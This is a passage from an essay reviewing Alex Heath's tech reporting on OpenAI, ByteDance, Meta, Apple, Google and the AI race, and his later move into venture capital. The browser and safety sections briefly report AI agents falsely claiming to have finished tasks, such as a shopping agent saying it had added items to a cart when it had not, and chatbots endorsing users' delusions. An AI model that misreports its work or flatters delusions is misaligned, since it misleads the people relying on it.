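Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the company approves every customer for the service and has ways to detect misuse and cut off access, but he didn't say whether ByteDance had broken the rules. By 6:40 that evening, OpenAI had told Heath that it had suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, although it said ByteDance's use of its API had been "minimal".

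It is odd that a team could keep hitting its limit while making minimal use of the service. OpenAI may have been referring only to an account ByteDance held with it directly, while most of the traffic went through Microsoft. In that case, the suspension would have left most of ByteDance's access in place. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to play down how much a competitor had taken. Either way, documents, chat logs and ByteDance's own statement supported Heath's main claim, making this the best documented of his stories about OpenAI and its rivals.

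Heath reported that smaller companies also commonly built on GPT's output. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, told him that many startups were "just taking that risk." At Google, a researcher had quit because colleagues wanted to use ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website. Google's employees hadn't misused the API, though, and the people Heath interviewed agreed that misusing it was highly unusual for a company with ByteDance's resources.

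Disputes over distillation have since become larger and more political. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI complained to members of Congress about DeepSeek. Closing accounts is still the most direct remedy, but a developer using thousands of fake accounts is harder to stop than one that signs up under its own name.

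### A social network and a round of bonuses

In April 2025, Heath and his colleague Kylie Robison reported on The Verge's main site that OpenAI was working on a social network. The company had an internal prototype with a feed built around ChatGPT's image generator, and Altman had been asking outsiders for their opinion. The project was still early, and Heath and Robison didn't know whether it would become a separate app or part of ChatGPT.

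Altman was still interested in August, when he told reporters about his plans for the company. At the end of September OpenAI released Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos. The prototype also had a feed of things people had made with OpenAI's software, but they were images. It isn't clear whether Sora grew out of the prototype. Heath and Robison's report holds up either way, because they reported only that OpenAI had a prototype.

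Heath devoted three issues of Command Line to OpenAI that August. The first, *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*, went out just after midnight on 8 August, hours after the launch of GPT-5, the company's new flagship model. Heath acknowledged that The Information had first reported the bonuses, and added the message in which Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and engineers, citing "movement in the market". Meta's recruiting was the obvious cause, but Heath's sources said Musk's xAI was also making aggressive offers.

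About 1,000 people, a third of the full-time staff, qualified for the awards. The most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each, while engineers would average hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay the money every quarter for two years, in stock, cash or both. An engineer awarded $400,000 would receive $50,000 a quarter, which would be a reason to stay if people who left lost the remaining payments, but Heath didn't say whether they would. He warned that the awards could make everyone else at the company jealous. OpenAI declined to comment.

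### Dinner with Altman

GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at coding and many other tasks, but users complained that it was cold. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 came out, and some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o, the previous default, for paying subscribers. It then invited ten reporters to a San Francisco restaurant on 14 August to question Altman, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Newton, one of the ten, called the invitation both a breath of fresh air and "damage control" in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

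Heath published his account at 8:35 the next morning. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman said in *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He then immediately promoted OpenAI's growth, saying API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day, and the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models.

The restaurant was loud, and the reporters published slightly different versions of the conversation. Newton, whose phone had trouble recording it, quoted Altman as saying "definitely screwed some things up". Heath and Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported that API traffic had doubled, while Newton wrote that API revenue had. Roytburg (2025) took some quotations from The Verge, and the article's headline, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, left out the words "some things".

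Altman said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers before long, and might invent a new kind of financial instrument to pay for them. He said the company already had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. He told the others at the table that OpenAI made a profit on running its models and would be very profitable without the cost of training, but he also said it would always be training the next model.

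He thought investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". According to The Verge's account, which PC Gamer quoted, he called it "insane" that startups of "three people and an idea" were raising money at such high valuations, and predicted that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount. The warning was strange because he needed trillions from investors himself, though he plainly meant other companies. He also said that chatbots had little room to get better at ordinary conversation, though the models were still improving quickly.

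Altman said "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, even 0.1% would be 700,000 people. He also criticized companies that made "Japanese anime sex bots" and said OpenAI would never do that. Two months later, Fortune (2025) contrasted a similar remark from an August podcast with OpenAI's decision to permit erotic material. Erotic text for adults is a different product from an animated companion, and Altman had also said at the dinner that he would try to let people use ChatGPT the way they wanted. Still, few readers of his August remarks would have expected the October announcement.

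He wanted to buy Google's Chrome browser if a court forced Google to sell it. Less than three weeks later, a judge let Google keep it.

### Fidji Simo's arrival

Altman also expected OpenAI to go public one day, with somebody else handling the investor calls. Heath asked him whether the company might become like Alphabet, where profits from Google's search engine pay for experimental projects. Altman listed a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and newer ideas such as robots and devices. "I can't run four companies," he said, adding that it was an open question whether he could run one.

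Heath saved the exchange for his 22 August issue, *The power shift inside OpenAI*, about Fidji Simo, who had just started as OpenAI's CEO of Applications. OpenAI (2025) had announced her appointment in May, earlier than Altman wanted, because of a leak. Simo had run the Facebook app and taken the grocery delivery company Instacart public. Heath wrote that she would oversee most of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees, including Lightcap and the chief financial officer, while Altman kept research, computing and hardware. He noted that the reporting lines weren't final.

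Ten reporters at the dinner heard much the same material, but Heath used his own question to explain a change in who ran the company. He concluded that Altman didn't want the responsibilities of running the next big technology company, which fits what Altman had said about himself. Heath also expected OpenAI's next app to be a browser, but Sora came first and the browser followed three weeks later, in October.

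The arrangement lasted less than a year. In April 2026 Simo went on medical leave, telling employees she had postponed tests and treatment to avoid missing a day of work (Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026)). Lightcap moved to special projects and reported directly to Altman again. Simo left in July but stayed on as an adviser, and Lightcap announced his departure in August, as OpenAI prepared to go public (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)). Because Simo left for health reasons, her departure is little evidence of whether Altman could have permanently handed over so much of the company.

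## How Heath saw the AI race, and how close he was to the companies

When Heath started his own newsletter, Sources, in September 2025, he told readers that control of "talent, distribution, and compute" would define the next era of technology. Distribution means the ways a product reaches people, such as a phone, a browser or a search box, and compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. For more than two years, Command Line had covered AI in much the same way, as a contest among companies that each had some of these things and would pay heavily for the rest.

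### Chips and researchers

In the summer of 2023, chips were the scarcest of the three. Heath spent a week talking to AI labs, cloud providers and startups for *Inside the hunt for AI chips*, the issue of 11 August, and found that everyone expected Nvidia's H100 to be nearly unobtainable until at least the middle of 2024. New orders took about six months. Suppliers had let down so many buyers that some buyers now asked for photos and serial numbers as proof that the chips existed.

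His main example was a very small company. Evan Conrad and Alex Gajewski had raised less than $1 million for a startup, then found that training a large language model would require a long chip rental, with several million dollars due upfront, so they decided to rent out chips themselves. Their San Francisco Compute Group planned to auction short contracts on more than 500 H100s at close to $2 an hour per chip, about a quarter of what Heath had heard Amazon charged. The cluster cost around $24 million, which they borrowed from a bank with the chips as collateral. At $2 an hour, 500 chips in constant use would bring in just under $9 million a year. The group would need almost three years of full bookings to earn back the price, before electricity and interest, so the bank was counting on the chip shortage to last.

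Conrad also feared that many scientific institutions would have to pause their research, so the issue covered people the race was pricing out as well as the big companies. By the end of the year Heath was calling H100s "the tech industry's new gold". One analyst had told him that supply would probably catch up in the second half of 2024. A year after that, Altman was still telling reporters at dinner that OpenAI had run out of GPUs.

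Heath wrote in The Verge on 13 June 2025 that hiring the best AI researcher is like hiring a star basketball player, because there are very few of them "and you have to pay up." Five weeks later, in *Why AI is moving from chatbots to the browser* (Heath, 2025), he remarked a little drily that researchers' job moves were "getting covered like NBA trades now, apparently." The same issue also listed recent moves. By Heath's count, Meta had by then hired five of the 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That figure is more informative than the salaries because it gives some idea of how much of OpenAI's know-how had moved.

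The basketball comparison explains the pay better than the results. According to Bosworth, Llama 4 disappointed because Meta had stopped its exploratory research, a management failure that hiring stars can't fix by itself. Still, Meta's new lab released its first model in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring spree.

### Apple, Google and the browser

Heath's essay on Apple in the 13 June issue is his clearest argument about distribution. He doubted that Apple's leaders appreciated "the meteorite that is heading their way." He argued that AI companies moved much faster than Apple's release schedule, and that by the time Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was good enough, people would be attached to rival assistants that remembered them. Apple had just opened its own models to app developers for free, but the models could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, or roughly 3,000 words, and Apple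 would update them only along with its operating systems. Heath also thought most people didn't care about Apple's privacy promises, since they were already telling ChatGPT their secrets.

But Heath didn't expect AI to hurt Apple's business soon, or people to give up their phones. Apple's later deal to build its assistant on Google's Gemini supports his low opinion of Apple's models. It also suggests that AI threatened Apple less than he thought, because a company that makes the phone can buy a model from another company.

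Heath viewed Google more favorably. On 25 July 2025, in an issue headlined "Google gets its swag back", he wrote that "ChatGPT is not making Google Search obsolete". He had found Google's executives confident at their developer conference in May and said he was beginning to see why. In December, after the industry's main research conference, he wrote that Google was "surging".

He was less reliable at predicting court rulings. Google pays Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Safari, and in December 2023 Heath didn't see how a court could let that continue. In *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heath, 2024), he correctly predicted that Google would keep its Chrome browser, but added that there was "no doubt" its days of buying distribution were over. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the payments could continue, and Heath covered the decision in the last issue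 of Command Line.

By July 2025 Heath thought the next contest would be over the browser. A chatbot can't see most of a person's online life, but a browser is already logged in to their email and bank account, and an AI system needs that access to do things for them. Heath tested Comet, a browser from Perplexity, and found it brittle. It sometimes reported finishing tasks it hadn't. When a colleague asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to find a lamp on Etsy, it took 50 minutes and then wrongly reported that it had put items in her cart. Heath still bet that reasoning models would keep improving and that the chatbot and the browser would merge. OpenAI released its own browser that October.

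### The wall

Heath wrote the November 2024 issue from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, which the journalist Eric Newcomer ran for about 350 executives, engineers and investors. Attendees talked about a "wall", meaning that labs were getting less improvement than they had expected from adding data and computing power. Heath said he had been the first to report that Google and others were seeing this.

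Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the only AI chief executive Heath heard disagree. Amodei said that nothing in the field led him to expect a slowdown. Heath thought he had little to support this, and pointed out that Anthropic still hadn't released the next version of Opus, its largest model. Heath also found Amodei's claim that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 hard to reconcile with the state of the industry.

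Heath was right about the date, but Amodei was right that models would keep improving quickly. They did so in 2025 and 2026, largely through the reasoning methods that Heath's sources had told him to watch. Command Line reported what industry insiders were saying to each other, and most of them were too pessimistic that week.

### Safety at the edges

None of the fourteen issues of Command Line sampled here led with a story about safety staff, AI regulation or the risk of losing control of AI. The sample consists of six complete issues from January 2023 to July 2025 and the openings of eight more from the summer of 2025. These are only about a tenth of what a weekly newsletter publishes in that time, and ten of them come from that one summer, so they are too few and too concentrated to show how often Heath wrote about safety. An April 2024 issue outside the sample included Zuckerberg's views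 on existential risk.

When Heath mentions the dangers of advanced AI in these issues, he is usually brief. On 15 December 2023 he wrote that he didn't "buy" Altman's suggestion that worries about superintelligence contributed to his firing. Later testimony from OpenAI's directors supports Heath. In the same issue, he linked to a new OpenAI paper "on how AI could teach AI to not destroy the world." His entire comment was "(This will all end fine.)" In the paper, OpenAI researchers tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. Heath's joke may express real unease or only mild skepticism, and he did not report what the researchers found.

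Eleven months later he wrote that slower progress "may not be a bad thing", citing the frenetic pace of the past year rather than any danger. He ended his report on the summit with Amodei's reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses fears about AI by saying it is only math: "Isn't your brain just math?" Heath mentioned that Amodei had spoken at the US AI Safety Institute earlier that day, but didn't report what he had said there. In June 2025 Heath gave one line in his link list to a *New York Times* report on chatbots that endorsed people's mystical delusions.

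In his issue on browsers, Heath reported that AI agents need access to a person's bank account to be useful, and that current agents falsely report completing tasks. Together, these are a safety problem, but Heath missed the opportunity to address it and treated the false reports as bugs that better models would fix.

Governments appear in these issues mainly as antitrust enforcers, deciding who may buy a startup or pay for a place on the iPhone.

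The Verge did cover safety elsewhere. In May 2024 it reported the resignation of Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's team on long-term risks, in *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. That month it also covered the company's new safety committee, led by Altman (Roth, in *OpenAI has a new safety team*). Heath had promised in *Introducing Command Line* to focus on "the people and strategies" behind the biggest companies, so he could reasonably leave such stories to colleagues, although a quarrel between OpenAI's safety researchers and its management also involves people and strategy.

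### Interviews and leaks

Access reporting is journalism that depends on interviews and goodwill from the people it covers. A reporter who wants another interview may ask easier questions or avoid subjects that would end the relationship. Heath had a lot of access to protect. Zuckerberg spoke to him at least four times between 2023 and September 2025, and Altman gave him an interview within two weeks of being fired.

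But Heath also kept publishing information that companies wanted to keep private. He printed Bosworth's remarks to staff while Meta was trying to find leakers, and ByteDance lost its OpenAI account because of what he reported from its internal documents. He then asked Microsoft whether it would cut ByteDance off as well. He kept his access to Meta even after criticizing its strategy. Zuckerberg was the first guest on Heath's new podcast, seven weeks after Heath wrote that Meta had given up on beating ChatGPT.

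Zuckerberg had his own reasons to keep talking to Heath. He wanted to reach AI researchers, many of whom read Heath, and a company that expects its meetings to leak benefits from giving its own account. A reporter with good leaks also depends less on any single interview. The leaks are therefore strong evidence that Heath would publish what companies disliked, but weaker evidence about what he asked in interviews with chief executives.

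Interviews and leaks both come from people inside the companies. Employees leak about what affects them, mostly pay, reorganizations and unreleased products, while executives talk about strategy. A newsletter built on these sources gets less from people who use the products or study their harms from outside. This reliance on insiders probably did more than any fear of losing an interview to keep Command Line focused on the race.

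Heath's account of the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in his *Sources* column for The Verge (2026), is a good example of the news his access to AI executives produced. He asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about OpenAI's decision to test ads in ChatGPT. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined in the next day, and Heath told readers, "I helped start the news cycle." His question was fair, but the resulting news was about executives sniping at a rival lab.

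His wording could also follow his sources. In the launch post for Sources, he listed "Sam Altman overturning an attempted boardroom coup at OpenAI" among his scoops. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss their chief executive, so "coup" is how Altman's side would describe it. By then Helen Toner had publicly explained the directors' reasons. This is only one phrase in a promotional post, but it is consistent with the weekend of the firing, when Heath heard more from Altman's camp than from the board.

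### From The Verge to venture capital

Heath announced Sources on 16 September 2025. He planned to publish at least two issues a week. He stayed on at The Verge as a contributor, and it would republish one of the issues each week. He was also starting a podcast, Access, with his friend Ellis Hamburger, in partnership with Vox Media. The first paid issue of Sources, on 17 September, was to carry an exclusive preview of the podcast's first episode, an interview with Zuckerberg released the next day.

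Zuckerberg thus helped Heath sell two new products in their first week. At The Verge, Heath would have lost a story if someone refused him an interview, but now he could lose income as well. His *About* page lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among his subscribers' employers.

On 26 August 2026, *Time* published Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), a cover story based on extensive interviews with OpenAI's leaders. Fifteen days later, he announced in *Joining Sound Ventures* (2026) that he was becoming a partner at Sound Ventures, an investment firm in Los Angeles. He wrote that he had got to know many influential founders, and added, "Now I want to back them."

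Sound had invested $55 million in OpenAI and $35 million in Anthropic in 2023, according to Newcomer, the newsletter run by the host of the Cerebral Valley summit. It later raised about $370 million more for OpenAI and $400 million for Anthropic through single-investment funds. "I am hanging up my capital J journalist hat," Heath told Newcomer. He was leaving what Newcomer called the "adversarial scoop game", but would still publish interviews and write about startups, including some he invests in. Sources had brought in more than $1 million in its first year, mostly from sponsors. Heath said he would keep running it independently of Sound, with guests from inside and outside the firm's portfolio.

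Separate ownership doesn't remove the conflict, since a partner at Sound has an interest in how well OpenAI and Anthropic do. That interest may also discourage leaks, because an OpenAI engineer with a damaging memo has little reason to send it to an investor in OpenAI.

The move reveals much less about Command Line. Heath wrote that he met Guy Oseary, Sound's co-founder, "about a year ago", around the time the newsletter ended, so the job can hardly have shaped it. It is harder to rule out an influence on the *Time* profile. Heath's post doesn't date his talks with Sound, which began with the idea of an advisory role, but they may well have overlapped with his reporting on a company in which Sound had a large stake.

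He also wrote that he had long been interested in venture capital, and that much of what he enjoyed about journalism, such as spotting a trend early, carries over to investing. That suggests a sympathy with founders that probably predates the job, but it doesn't show that he ever went easy on one. Showing that would require a specific example, such as a story he had confirmed and chose not to run.
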